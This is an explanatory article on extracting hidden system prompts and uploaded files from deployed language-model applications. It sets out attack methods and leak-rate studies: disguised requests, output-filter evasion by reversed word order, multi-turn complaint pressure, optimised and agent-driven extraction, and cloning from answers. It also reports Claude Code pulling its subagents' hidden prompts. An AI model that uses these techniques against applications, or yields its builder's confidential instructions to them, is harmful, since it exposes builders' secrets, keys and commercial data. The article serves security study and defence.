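# Extraction of system prompts and uploaded files from deployed language model applications: methods, leak rates and law

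## What is hidden in a language model application, and from whom

A large language model is a program that continues a text by computing which words are likely to come next. Most people use such models inside applications, such as a shop's customer service chat or an assistant that plans holidays. The person or company that makes the application, its builder, usually takes an existing model, writes instructions for it (the system prompt) and often uploads documents for it to draw on (knowledge files). Users normally see neither, but many have found that they can get the instructions, and sometimes the documents, by typing the right messages into the chat. This is called extraction. Security researchers measure it as a weakness, and some builders regard it as theft. Whether it is unlawful depends on rules about trade secrets, computer access, copyright, contract and data protection, most of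 which predate such applications.

### How an application is put together

A hypothetical travel agency in Lisbon sets up an assistant to answer customers' questions. The five sentences of its system prompt tell it to plan trips within Portugal only, keep answers short, recommend the agency's partner hotels first, give no price without a date, and never disclose these instructions. The last sentence is a defensive instruction. The agency also uploads two knowledge files: a sixty-page guide to walking routes and a spreadsheet listing each partner hotel's room rate and the commission the hotel pays the agency.

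The agency can do all this by filling in a form, without writing code. On ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat service, the form produces a custom GPT. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* separates the fields that users see (name, description, sample questions) from the instructions, which apply to every conversation, and from the knowledge files. A builder can attach up to 20 of these files, each up to 512 MB. The guide advises builders to put rules in the instructions and reference material in the files. The builder can also switch on tools that search the web or connect to an outside service, such as a train timetable. Another tool runs code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the application can also open the uploaded files.

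A customer asks where to stay in Évora for two nights in May. The platform's software first searches the files. Such software usually cuts each document into passages in advance and stores a list of numbers representing the meaning of each passage. It converts the question into numbers in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Here it returns two rows of the spreadsheet and nothing from the walking guide. It then joins the system prompt, the two rows, any earlier messages and the question, splits the text into tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model works with) and sends the whole sequence to the model. The model adds one token at a time to the sequence until it produces a token that marks the end. The customer reads that a partner hotel inside the old walls has double rooms at €95.

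Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLeak*, a study of automated extraction, write the core of this process as a formula:

*r* = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*p* ⊕ *q*)

Here *p* is the system prompt, *q* is the user's query, ⊕ joins two pieces of text, *f*<sub>θ</sub> is the model with trained parameters θ, and *r* is the response. If the application also retrieves from files, it adds the selected passages *d*, and the model receives *p* ⊕ *d* ⊕ *q*.

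The formula shows why hiding anything is difficult. Platforms put markers between the builder's text and the user's, and model providers train their models to give the builder's text priority. But the markers are tokens too, and the model computes each word of its answer from everything that came before it. A system prompt that the model could not read would have no effect. "Hidden" therefore means only that the interface does not display the text. In the Évora conversation, the two spreadsheet rows contained the hotels' commissions as well as their rates. The answer left out the commissions, but they were part of the model's input.

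Users can reach some of the agency's material more directly than the rest. The system prompt is in the input at every turn. A passage from an uploaded file enters only when the search selects it. According to OpenAI's *How do I delete files I upload?*, content that has entered a conversation stays accessible for as long as that conversation exists. The walking guide is in the platform's storage and never entered the input, but if the agency has switched on the code sandbox, the sandbox can open the whole file.

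The builder may not have written all of the hidden text. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of recovered text that begins with a general passage explaining to the model what a GPT is, then gives the builder's instructions. In another example, the reply stopped after the general passage, and the researchers had to try again because that passage reveals nothing about the particular application.

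### Who sees and controls what

Four parties have a hand in the Lisbon assistant, and they see very different amounts of it.

| Party | In the example | What it sees | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The customer | The application's name and description, the user's own messages, the answers | What to type, and how often |
| Builder | The travel agency | The system prompt and the knowledge files | The wording, the files, the choice of tools |
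| Platform operator | The company that hosts the assistant | The stored prompt, the files and the conversations | Servers, interface, file search, access rights, any filter on answers |
| Model provider | The company that trained the model | The joined sequence, if it runs the model itself | Training, and so how the model handles conflicting instructions |

The builder's position is weaker than the table suggests. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* states that builders cannot view users' conversations with their GPTs, so the agency would have no transcripts to check for an extraction. The agency also cannot keep its GPT on one model. A builder recommends a model, but users can switch to another that is available to them, and when OpenAI retires a model, it moves the GPTs that used it to a similar one. A defensive instruction that worked when the agency tested it may be running on a different model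 a few months later.

Users work from outside the application. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, assume an attacker who knows neither the prompt nor the model's internals and has only the public interface, but can send unlimited messages. Repetition helps the attacker because models choose their words partly at random, so a message that is refused once may succeed the next time. Yu and colleagues allowed three attempts per attack for this reason.

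Yang and colleagues treat the platform operator as the defender. They assume that it usually has access to the model's parameters but will not retrain the model to protect one application, because the same model serves its other products. This assumption fits OpenAI or Alibaba well but fits Poe less well, because Quora, which runs Poe, hosts applications there that use other companies' models. Applications can also send data to outside services. If the assistant looks up a train, part of the customer's message may go to the timetable company, and OpenAI says it has no control over what such a company does with it.

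One party can hold several of these roles. OpenAI is the builder, platform operator and model provider for the custom GPTs it has made itself, 16 of which Yu and colleagues tested. If the Lisbon agency ran the assistant on its own website and paid only for access to a model, it would be the platform operator as well as the builder. It would then hold the conversation logs and be responsible for the servers. Users and builders are even harder to separate. Ma et al. (2025), who studied people who make and use GPTs, point out that both hold the same type of OpenAI account. A rival agency can therefore question the assistant from the same account it uses to build its own.

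### What counts as extraction

Extraction is obtaining a system prompt or knowledge file through the application's own user-facing interface, against the builder's wishes. Yu and colleagues define it more narrowly for prompts, as "deceiving" a GPT into disclosure. It seems better to leave deceit out of the definition. Some applications reveal their instructions to anyone who asks plainly, and whether typing words into a program deceives anybody is a legal question that a definition should not settle in advance. The builder's wishes must remain part of the definition, because reading a prompt that the builder has published is not extraction.

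Extraction and indirect prompt injection, which people often confuse, usually have different wrongdoers and harm different people. Prompt injection is input written to make a model depart from its instructions. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, calls it direct when it arrives in the user's own message and indirect when it arrives from an external source. If a hotel plants a sentence on its web page that makes the Lisbon assistant praise that hotel above the others, the attacker is a third party and the customer is a victim. In extraction, the customer is the attacker and usually uses direct injection. The two can overlap, because planted text could also be written to draw out the system prompt.

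Extraction differs from the recovery of training data, in which a model can sometimes reproduce passages from the text its provider trained it on. Those passages influenced θ in the formula above, whereas extraction targets *p* and *d*, which the application supplies afresh with each message. If the agency rewrites its prompt this afternoon, a user who extracts it this evening gets the new version, while training data stays in the model until the provider changes the model. Training data also tends to belong to authors and website owners, while the prompt and files tend to belong to the builder.

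In an ordinary server breach, someone steals the agency's password or finds a fault in the platform's servers, then copies the files directly without going through the model. Most incidents are clearly either a breach or extraction, but Yu and colleagues describe one that had elements of both. In 2023 OpenAI's servers answered certain requests with details of custom GPTs that the ordinary web page did not show, including the names and sizes of uploaded files and the specifications of connections to outside services. This disclosure resulted from a fault in the platform's access rules and did not involve a model. The researchers then used the file names to write chat messages asking for particular files, which was extraction. They reported the fault, and by the time they published, OpenAI had acted to stop direct requests from returning the details.

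### From GPT-3 to custom GPTs

The technique slightly predates the academic work on it. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed in September 2022 that a user could make GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, abandon its instructions simply by telling it to. The British computer scientist Simon Willison named this "prompt injection". The blogger Shawn Wang used the method to expose the prompts behind Notion AI, a commercial writing assistant.

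The first academic account, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), followed on 17 November 2022. It distinguished two aims an attacker might have: goal hijacking, which diverts the model to another task, and prompt leaking, which gets it to print its instructions. Simple handwritten inputs could misdirect GPT-3. According to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), the tests covered 35 scenarios of the kind a developer could build on OpenAI's models, so they demonstrated the weakness without measuring how common it was among products in use.

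The next case came within three months. Microsoft had just added a chat mode to its search engine, Bing, and Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, got it to print its rules. The extract that Willison (2023) posted on 9 February gives the chat mode's internal name, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing that name. The printed rules also included one to refuse any request for them because they were "confidential and permanent".

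At first, nobody outside Microsoft could be sure that the text was real. Language models readily invent plausible text, and The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* warned that this might be an example. Liu's best evidence was that the model kept repeating much the same wording. Caitlin Roulston, Microsoft's director of communications, then told The Verge that the rules were genuine and were part of a list of controls that the company was still adjusting (*These are Microsoft's Bing AI secret rules*). An update to the Ars Technica report *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* dates the confirmation to 14 February. Researchers seldom get such confirmation, so for most applications they can't check a supposed leak against the real hidden text (the ground truth).

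Until November 2023, most hidden prompts belonged to companies that employed programmers. On 6 November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023) announced that anyone could make a version of ChatGPT by combining instructions, extra knowledge and skills, and share it with others. People went on to make more than three million. Teachers, hobbyists and small firms now had prompts to keep secret, as well as whole documents. By the end of the month, Yu and colleagues had tested more than 200 custom GPTs and extracted the prompts from most of them.

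OpenAI is withdrawing GPTs from every ChatGPT plan. In affected Enterprise workspaces, it ended the creation of new GPTs on 26 October 2026 and scheduled the standard retirement of existing ones for 11 December. Builders may be able to move their hidden instructions and knowledge into the replacement, which OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes as a bundle of connected apps and "skills". A skill can contain instructions, examples and code. According to OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT*, the administrators of a company's workspace can open and download the skills made there, so employees cannot keep the contents of their skills secret from them.

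### How many builders want secrecy

Poe lets builders choose whether to keep their applications' system prompts confidential. Hui and colleagues found that 3,945 of 7,165 applications on Poe (55%) had confidential prompts. The figure dates from 2024 and covers only one platform. Because builders can choose the setting in a moment, the figure doesn't show how much they would mind a leak.

Some builders go to slightly more trouble and write a defensive instruction into the prompt. In 2026 Yang and colleagues examined 1,200 applications on six platforms, including Poe and OpenAI's GPT Store, and found such instructions in about 52% of those whose prompts had leaked. That figure excludes the few applications that did not leak, but even if none of them had a defensive instruction, the share across the whole sample would be about 46%. Two different measures, two years apart, therefore put the share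 of builders who want secrecy at roughly half.

Builders' reasons for secrecy depend on what they have to hide. Hui and colleagues stress that an application's performance depends heavily on its prompt, so builders treat the prompt as intellectual property. Yu and colleagues add that someone who has both the prompt and the files can copy the application and pass it off as their own. The agency in Lisbon probably has less reason to worry about its five sentences than about the commission column. A competitor could write similar sentences in ten minutes, but the commission column would show a rival what to offer each hotel and show each hotel what the others pay.

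## How users get a model to reveal its instructions

A rival agency that tries to extract the Lisbon assistant's five sentences of instructions may get the exact wording or only a paraphrase. It may also get neither, but write its own prompt that makes a model answer in much the same way. Researchers have described all three results as extracting or stealing a prompt, so a builder who hears that an application "leaked" cannot tell from that word which one occurred.

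### Text, paraphrase and imitation

A verbatim copy contains the whole prompt, including strings that work only if they are exact, such as a password that a builder carelessly left in. A paraphrase would lose the password but still reveal the rules. If an assistant tells a competitor that it puts partner hotels first, the competitor has learned the most useful fact in the prompt, even without its exact wording.

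Paraphrases are harder to check, because a reply can share most of the prompt's words and still get its meaning wrong. In an example from *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the true prompt tells an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise coming meetings. ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gave 84 out of 100 to a version telling the agent to refuse these tasks and 27 to a terse outline with the right content.

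An imitation of a system prompt need not contain any of the original text. A patient user could ask the Lisbon assistant forty ordinary questions, notice that the answers are short and that the same dozen hotels come first, and copy the service by writing a prompt that produces both effects. But the user would not learn why those hotels come first, and the new prompt would miss any rule that the forty questions never triggered. The builder has therefore lost the secret if it was a distinctive way of answering, but not if it was the reasons behind the answers.

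### Asking plainly

The system prompt is part of the model's input, so asking for it is much like asking for a summary of a document, unless training or the prompt itself leads the model to refuse. In 2024 tests by Hui and colleagues, hand-written queries recovered the exact prompts of 20% of 50 applications on Poe.

Plain requests still worked on some products in 2026. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its system prompt, and it disclosed instructions 6,973 tokens long. Claude Code hands parts of its work to subagents, each with its own prompt. The subagents at first refused to disclose these, but Claude Code got their prompts after the researchers told it to use harder methods.

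Repeating a plain request may not improve the result. In tests on another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers compared each recovered prompt with the true one and scored their similarity in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Plain requests scored 0.80 whether the attacker had three attempts or ten. An attacker that varied its approach scored 0.76 with three attempts and 0.89 with ten.

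### Disguising the request

A user can ask for a model's instructions as a table, a translation, a page of technical documentation or a coded string. Zheng and colleagues explain why this can work by drawing on earlier research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its safety rules. Providers train models to refuse certain requests, but models can handle many more formats than that training covers, so a request in an unusual format may get through. A user can also claim to be a developer or offer a favour in return, which puts the model's training to be helpful in conflict with its training to keep secrets. The best disguise varies by model. The researchers' automated attacker came to favour a documentation format on Claude Sonnet 4 and a structured data format on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

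Encoding can also evade output filters. Some applications compare each answer with the system prompt and block it if the two match. Hui and colleagues had the model reverse the word order of its reply so that the filter found no match, then put the words back in order.

Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid a request for the system prompt between two harmless questions. When the prompts contained no defence, this recovered 87% to 99% of them from GPT-4 and 29% to 63% from GPT-4.1, depending on which of three collections the prompts came from. They counted only close copies, with a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original.

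### Pressure over several turns

A user can try again after the model refuses. In *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) measured how much more a second message extracts. They built a question-answering application whose system prompt contained task instructions and two short documents on news, finance, law or medicine that were relevant to the user's question.

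In the first message, the attacker asked a genuine question and added a request to print the hidden text. In the second, the attacker complained that the model had forgotten part of its task and repeated the request. The complaint exploits sycophancy, models' tendency to give way when a user contradicts them. Averaged over ten models with no defences, the first message succeeded in 17.7% of trials and the second in 86.2%. For GPT-4, the success rate rose from 1.6% to 99.9%.

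To find out which part of the second message mattered, the researchers tried the parts separately in a smaller set of trials.

| First message | Second message | Average success after the second message |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | Complaint only | 21% |
| Question only | Complaint and request | 57.5% |
| Question and request | Repeated request | 47.2% |
| Question and request | Complaint and repeated request | 86.5% |

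With persistence alone, the attacker succeeded in just under half of trials, and the complaint added almost 40 percentage points. But on medical questions, Google's Gemini Pro leaked in 29% of trials after the first message and in only 3% after the second.

Agarwal and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the reply reproduced about 90% of either the instructions or the documents, so some successes revealed no instructions. On the closed commercial models, about 79% of second messages revealed the instructions, with or without the documents. These figures are historical because all ten models date from 2024 or earlier.

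### Queries found by optimisation

An attacker can have a computer search for a query instead of writing one. PLeak, which Hui and colleagues published in 2024, runs the search on a stand-in model that the attacker controls, using system prompts the attacker already knows. The program adds a trial query to each prompt and measures how far the model's reply is from repeating that prompt. Because the attacker has the stand-in's parameters, the program can estimate which token substitution would bring the reply closer, then make that substitution and measure again.

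PLeak first tries to recover only the opening few tokens of the prompt, then extends the target step by step, because a search that aimed for the whole prompt from the start would easily get stuck. The opening matters most because a model that has begun reproducing a text tends to continue. Finally, the attacker sends several finished queries to the real application and keeps the text the replies share.

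PLeak recovered the exact prompts of 68% of the 50 Poe applications, more than three times as many as the hand-written queries did. It relies on a query found on one model also working on another. When Zheng and colleagues tried it in 2026 on a prompt they knew, allowing three attempts, it scored 0.77 on DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open model, but 0.45 on GPT-4o.

Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PrivAgent*, used reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write the queries. During training, this attacker queried models whose prompts the researchers knew, and a program rewarded it according to how closely each reply matched the true prompt. The method needs no access to the target's parameters. The trained attacker could then work on applications with unknown prompts, and it succeeded on all the GPT Store applications tested. Zheng and colleagues, who use the method's later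 name, LeakAgent, object that it was trained on only 87 prompts and without accounting for defences.

### Working backwards from the answers

An attacker can also study the application's output instead of asking for the hidden text. Marketplaces such as PromptBase sell prompts and show buyers a sample input and output, but offer no chat window where an attacker could ask for the prompt. In *PRSA*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to reconstruct a prompt from one such sample.

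They first collect public prompts of the same kind, say for advertising copy. A model guesses each prompt from a sample of its output. The program runs the guess and records how the new output differs from the original in style, logic and sentence structure. Over many prompts, these records show what guesses in that category tend to miss, and the model uses them to guess the prompt for sale. The program then removes words that came from the sample input. For example, it would have to remove "Évora" from a guess based on the Évora conversation before the guess could be used to plan a trip to Porto.

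An attack succeeds here if the reconstructed prompt does the same job as the original, whether or not the texts match. The August 2025 version of *PRSA* reports a success rate of 46.1% for marketplace prompts, compared with 17.8% for earlier methods, and 52% in application stores, compared with 39%. An attack on a marketplace prompt cost between 1.3% and 12.3% of the prompt's price. *PRSA* also reports a higher risk for prompts that share more mutual information with their output, meaning that the output narrows down the possible prompts further. A rule that shapes every answer is therefore easier to infer than one that rarely applies.

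In 2025 Qian, Peng and colleagues, in *Uncovering Prompt Elements*, used a similar approach on live applications, asking only harmless questions. They divide a system prompt into elements such as role, tone, goal and constraints, and write questions likely to bring out each one. A compliment, for instance, can lead a model to describe its intended tone. A program groups similar sentences from the answers, keeps the longest in each group and joins these into a new prompt. The program then compares the answers this prompt produces with the original application's and adjusts the prompt accordingly.

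Qian and colleagues report that the clones' answers were up to 85% similar to the originals, while the same model with no system prompt scored 76%. Both figures use the best match among several samples for each question. On the median match, the clone scored 76% and the bare model 68%. Cloning therefore added about eight or nine percentage points, on questions that the researchers had chosen because the original prompt visibly affected the answers. On three factual questions, the clone's median score was no better than the bare model's. When the researchers switched to other underlying models, however, the clones produced answers closer to the original application's than the original prompt did, so an imitator may not want the original prompt.

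### Why a defensive instruction can lose

A defensive instruction does little to stop users from inferring the system prompt from the model's answers. The Lisbon assistant, for example, cannot put partner hotels first without showing users which hotels come first. In *PRSA*'s 2024 tests on GPTs with defensive instructions, prompt injection succeeded 8% of the time and inference from answers up to 48%.

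Studies differ on how well a defensive instruction stops direct requests, though some of the difference may come from how they measured success. Das and colleagues found that such an instruction cut the success rate of their queries to 0% on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, but left it at 65% to 75% on Gemma-2, a small open model from Google. They counted any reply with a similarity below 0.9 as a failure, so they might have missed paraphrases that gave away most of the rules. Zheng and colleagues tested four newer commercial models and found that a simple defensive instruction lowered the average similarity of the recovered text only from 0.72 to 0.68, and that similarity rose slightly on one of them, Claude Opus 4.5. Even without the instruction, their average was well below the threshold Das and colleagues used.

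In 2026 Yang and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models. As a model produces each token, it assigns every earlier token a weight, called attention, which governs how much information from that token enters the computation. The researchers compared the attention on the defensive instruction with the attention on the attacker's request, using what they call the defence attention ratio:

DAR = *A*<sub>def</sub> / (*A*<sub>def</sub> + *A*<sub>adv</sub>)

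Here *A*<sub>def</sub> is the average attention that the reply's tokens place on the tokens of the defensive instruction, and *A*<sub>adv</sub> is the same average for the request. A DAR of 0.5 means equal attention, and a DAR near 0 means that the instruction gets very little attention compared with the request. The researchers combined 10 system prompts, 200 requests and 100 defensive instructions, making 200,000 cases for each of three models. DAR tended to be lower when the model revealed its prompt than when it refused, and the difference appeared from the first token of the reply. The researchers called this shift of attention towards the request "attention drift".

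They then followed the computation in stages. The model computes a list of numbers, *q*, for the token it is about to produce and another list, *k*<sub>i</sub>, for each earlier token *i*. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by the square root of the lists' length, *d*<sub>k</sub>. This gives each earlier token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

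ℓ<sub>i</sub> = *q* · *k*<sub>i</sub> / √*d*<sub>k</sub>

*a*<sub>i</sub> = *e*<sup>ℓ<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> *e*<sup>ℓ<sub>j</sub></sup>

The two groups of tokens looked almost alike before scoring. The request's tokens then scored somewhat higher, which the researchers attribute to their being closer in meaning to the reply the model is about to write. After softmax, the gap was much wider.

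For example, suppose that "never", from the Lisbon agency's defensive sentence, has a score of 2 and the only other token, from the user's request, has a score of 3. Softmax replaces the scores with *e*² ≈ 7.39 and *e*³ ≈ 20.09, then divides each by their sum, 27.48. The weights are 0.27 and 0.73, so DAR is 0.27, even though "never" has 40% of the total score. If the request's token had scored 4, DAR would have been 0.12.

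A real input has many more tokens, most of them with negative scores that softmax reduces to very small weights. Yang and colleagues therefore derive an approximation from the few non-negative scores. It gives the ratio of the total attention on the request (A) to the total attention on the defensive instruction (D):

*P*<sub>A</sub> / *P*<sub>D</sub> ≈ *e*<sup>μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>D</sub></sup> × (|A| ρ<sub>A</sub>) / (|D| ρ<sub>D</sub>)

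In this formula |A| and |D| are the numbers of tokens, ρ is the share of them with non-negative scores, and μ is the average of those scores. On Llama-2, an older open model from Meta, 1.537% of the request's tokens had non-negative scores, averaging 0.335, compared with 1.388% of the defensive instruction's tokens, averaging 0.242. If both texts are equally long, the ratio is *e*<sup>0.093</sup> × 1.107, or about 1.22. The same calculation gives 1.19 for Llama-3.1 and 1.64 for Mistral. These ratios correspond to DARs between 0.38 and 0.46, which seem too high to explain the successful attacks in which the defensive instruction received almost no attention. A few tokens with much higher scores more likely explain those attacks, because averaging hides such tokens and softmax magnifies their effect.

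The study gives stronger evidence that attention drift accompanies extraction than that it causes extraction. The researchers sorted cases by outcome and mainly compared attention in the model's last layer, where most of the computation behind the next token is already complete. A model that was going to comply for some other reason might show the same pattern. The researchers' own defence, AREA, raises attention to the defensive instruction and reduces leaks. This is some evidence that drift causes extraction, but AREA's training also rewards refusals directly. All three models are also small and open, with seven or eight billion parameters. The results from GPT-4.1 and Gemma-2 suggest that a large commercial model can respond very differently to the same defensive instruction.

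### Automated agents in 2026

The attacker in *Just Ask* is an agent that chooses among many of these methods as it goes. It has 14 strategies that use a single message and 14 that use several, and up to 20 attempts per target. Before each attempt it gives every strategy *s* a score:

UCB(*s*) = *r̄*<sub>s</sub> + √2 × √(ln *N* / *n*<sub>s</sub>)

Here *r̄*<sub>s</sub> is the strategy's success rate so far, *N* is the total number of attempts and *n*<sub>s</sub> is the number that used this strategy. The second term favours strategies the agent has rarely tried. After ten attempts, a strategy that had worked three times out of six would score 1.38, while one that had failed on its only try would score 2.15, so the agent would try it again.

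In January 2026 Zheng and colleagues ran the agent against 41 commercially hosted models, 12 of them closed, and reported success with every one. The agent needed only one question for 33 of them, but 11 turns for OpenAI's GPT-5.2-codex. Only xAI's Grok produced the actual text of a prompt. Another 29% of the models gave detailed paraphrases that included specific rules, and 68% gave only a general account of their identity and principles.

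The researchers counted a success when the replies to repeated and varied requests had an agreement score of at least 0.7. Agreement is some evidence of accuracy. The two had a correlation of 0.94 in tests with a known prompt, and the agent's version of Grok's prompt scored 0.89 against the text that xAI had published. But all those tests had a prompt to find, and some of the 41 models may not have had one. The researchers reached them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and a model reached this way may have no hidden prompt. It could still describe its general principles consistently, because it learned them in training. Eleven of the 41 named the wrong company as their developer, an error that a provider's own instructions would be unlikely to contain. The 68% figure is therefore weak evidence of extraction.

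Products with known prompts provide a better test. The agent scored 0.87 on Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 on OpenAI's Codex CLI, two programming assistants whose source code is public. It did not consistently outperform older methods. With three attempts at a known prompt, a catalogue of hand-written requests called Raccoon scored higher than the agent on DeepSeek V3 (0.95 to 0.75) and Gemini Flash (0.94 to 0.81), matched it on Claude Sonnet 4, and scored slightly lower on GPT-4o (0.70 to 0.73).

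In November 2026 Li and colleagues tested an older extraction method on 150 prompts, ranging from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. The method recovered less as the prompts became longer and more structured. It also did worse when it had only the model's final answer and not its intermediate reasoning. Their own program, ExtraHerO, starts from a template of what a complex prompt usually contains. It fills in the template one part at a time and uses each recovered part to make the next question more specific.

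The researchers also tried ExtraHerO on six agents that operate a phone, browser or computer by reading the screen. They put the request in visible text on a web page, and the agents typed their replies. ExtraHerO beat earlier methods by an average of 12% on similarity of the recovered text and 34% on similarity of behaviour. All six agents ran on GPT-4o, so the results do not show how newer models would respond.

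On ordinary chatbots, also running on GPT-4o, ExtraHerO recovered 31% of the prompts' key terms, against 20% for the best earlier method. Invented content does not lower this score. In one example, ExtraHerO got full marks for the prompt of a warehouse stock bot, although it had added duties that were not in the original, including regulatory compliance and checks on supplier reliability.

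## What counts as a leak, and how often applications leak

Since 2023, researchers have reported that 80% to 99% of live applications leak their system prompts. Much of this variation comes from differences in the tests' rules, so the travel agency in Lisbon could not judge its own risk from any of these figures without knowing how the researchers counted leaks.

### What goes into a leak rate

Anyone who measures a leak rate has to decide which applications to test, how many times to try each one, how much of the prompt a reply must contain, and how to check that the text is real. Most of these choices fit into one formula:

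*L* = (number of applications where at least *m* of *n* replies have *s*(*r*, *p*) ≥ *t*) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of applications tested, *n* is the number of replies the tester collects from each, and *m* is the number of replies that must succeed. The function *s* scores how similar a reply *r* is to the true system prompt *p*, and *t* is the lowest score that counts as a leak.

Suppose a rival sends the Lisbon assistant ten messages, and four of the replies each reproduce three of the five sentences in its system prompt. This counts as a leak if a study requires only one reply containing at least half the prompt, but not if it requires 90% of the prompt or seven successful replies out of ten. A study that used the half-prompt threshold but counted attempts instead of applications would report a leak rate of 40%.

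The measured leak rate also depends on which applications are sampled. A sample of a store's most popular applications reflects the applications most users encounter. A random sample weights every application equally, whether it is an abandoned hobby project or an assistant with a million users.

In the laboratory studies, researchers could calculate *s* because they had the prompts. Researchers who test other people's applications don't have *p*, which is the main difficulty in measuring leaks. A model will often answer a request for its instructions, but the answer may be the real text, a loose paraphrase or an invention. For example, the Lisbon assistant's public description says it plans trips in Portugal. A model could use that alone to write a believable prompt about being a friendly travel expert who gives short answers, and half of it would happen to be right. Studies of live applications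 therefore replace *s* with something an outsider can observe, such as whether the model gives the same text again or whether a reviewer thinks the reply looks like a system prompt.

### 1,200 applications on six platforms

Yang and colleagues published the broadest measurement across platforms in June 2026. They chose 200 applications of varying popularity, function and category from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent-building services of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They gathered requests that security enthusiasts had published online and sent each request to each application ten times.

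If the developer had given contact details, the researchers verified a suspected leak by asking the developer whether the text was the real system prompt. Otherwise, they checked whether at least seven of the ten runs of one request produced replies with the same meaning. Two researchers then read the logs separately, and the case counted only if both judged it a leak.

By this rule 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, or 88.7%. The researchers withheld the platforms' names and labelled them A to F.

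| Platform | Leaked, out of 200 | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 178 | 89.0% |
| B | 181 | 90.5% |
| C | 186 | 93.0% |
| D | 162 | 81.0% |
| E | 170 | 85.0% |
| F | 187 | 93.5% |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between platforms D and F. Platform D might have a more resistant model, a filter on its answers or more careful builders, but because the figures are anonymous, we can't tell which of these explains the gap.

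About 52% of the applications that leaked, or about 553, had a defensive instruction. The exact leak rate of defended applications is unknown, because nobody could read the prompts of the 136 applications that did not leak. If all 136 were defended, the rate was 80% (553 of 689), and if none were, it was 100%. On these platforms, then, an application with a defensive instruction had at least a four in five chance of leaking to someone who tried a range of published requests.

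The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% interval around the overall rate:

0.887 ± 1.96 × √(0.887 × 0.113 / 1,200) ≈ 0.887 ± 0.018

The estimated leak rate is between 86.9% and 90.5%. This estimate assumes a random sample from one large population, but the researchers picked equal numbers of applications from platforms that may differ greatly in size. If they do, the overall rate could fall outside this range. It would be about 82% if platform D held 90% of all applications and the other five shared the rest equally, and about 93% if platform F held 90% instead.

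The interval also doesn't account for wrong verdicts. If one in twenty of the supposed leaks were made up, the rate would fall to 84.2%, a drop of more than twice the margin of sampling error.

### Whether consistent text is real text

Yang and colleagues told 368 developers about the leaks but do not report how many confirmed that the text was genuine. If each developer had made one of the leaking applications and all had confirmed the leak, the only evidence for the other 696 of the 1,064 leaks (65%) would still be consistency and the two reviewers' judgment.

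Getting the same rules each time a model is asked for its instructions is good evidence that it isn't inventing them at random, because invented details should vary between attempts. This consistency was Kevin Liu's best evidence in 2023 that he had extracted Bing's actual rules, and Microsoft later confirmed that they were real.

But a model can also be consistently wrong. It may make the same guess from an application's name and purpose ten times, particularly if the platform has set it to generate text with little randomness or if the request is the same each time. Reviewers who have never seen the original could easily find such a guess convincing.

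A builder can instruct an application to answer extraction attempts with fixed decoy text, a defense that Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) propose in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*. An application that followed this instruction perfectly would return the same false prompt every time. The paper's decoy is so short that a reviewer would probably recognize it as false, but a builder could write a longer one.

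For some leaks, there is better evidence than repetition. One travel-planning application in the sample had a working key for a mapping service in its prompt, which a model could hardly have guessed. Its developer cancelled the key after Yang and colleagues got in touch. For an ordinary prompt, a tester could compare the replies to different requests, such as a translation and a table, and look for details that the public description does not suggest. In the Lisbon assistant's case, the rule about giving no price without a date would be better evidence than the rule about Portugal.

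The seven-in-ten rule also misses some real leaks. If an application reveals its prompt in half of its replies, the chance that at least seven of ten replies to one request will reveal it is only 17%. If ten different requests each have that same independent chance, the chance that at least one meets the rule is 85%. The rule can therefore overcount or undercount leaks, and nobody can tell which error is larger without the original prompts. The 88.7% is safest to use as an estimate of the share of applications that gave stable, believable text.

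### What repetition does to the figure

The first sizeable measurement used a rule that was much easier to satisfy. In November 2023 Yu and colleagues tested 216 custom GPTs, 16 made by OpenAI and 200 from a public list. They allowed up to three attempts per attack and counted a success if any attempt produced the information they wanted. They obtained 210 system prompts, or 97.2%. All six failures were among the 96 GPTs without a code sandbox.

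They also tried to extract files from 24 GPTs and succeeded every time, which is the source of the often-repeated figure of 100%. The sample is so small that even if the true rate were 88%, 24 successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty.

The allowance of three attempts can account for a good deal of the 97.2%. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

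1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *q* = 0.7 and *n* = 3, this is 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973. A method that fails three times in ten can therefore produce a leak rate of 97%.

Some applications may be much more likely to leak than others. If 70% of applications always leak and 30% never do, the first attempt succeeds 70% of the time and two more attempts add nothing. A rate of 97.2% after three attempts could therefore come from a first-attempt rate between about 70% and 97%, depending on how much the GPTs differ in their chance of leaking.

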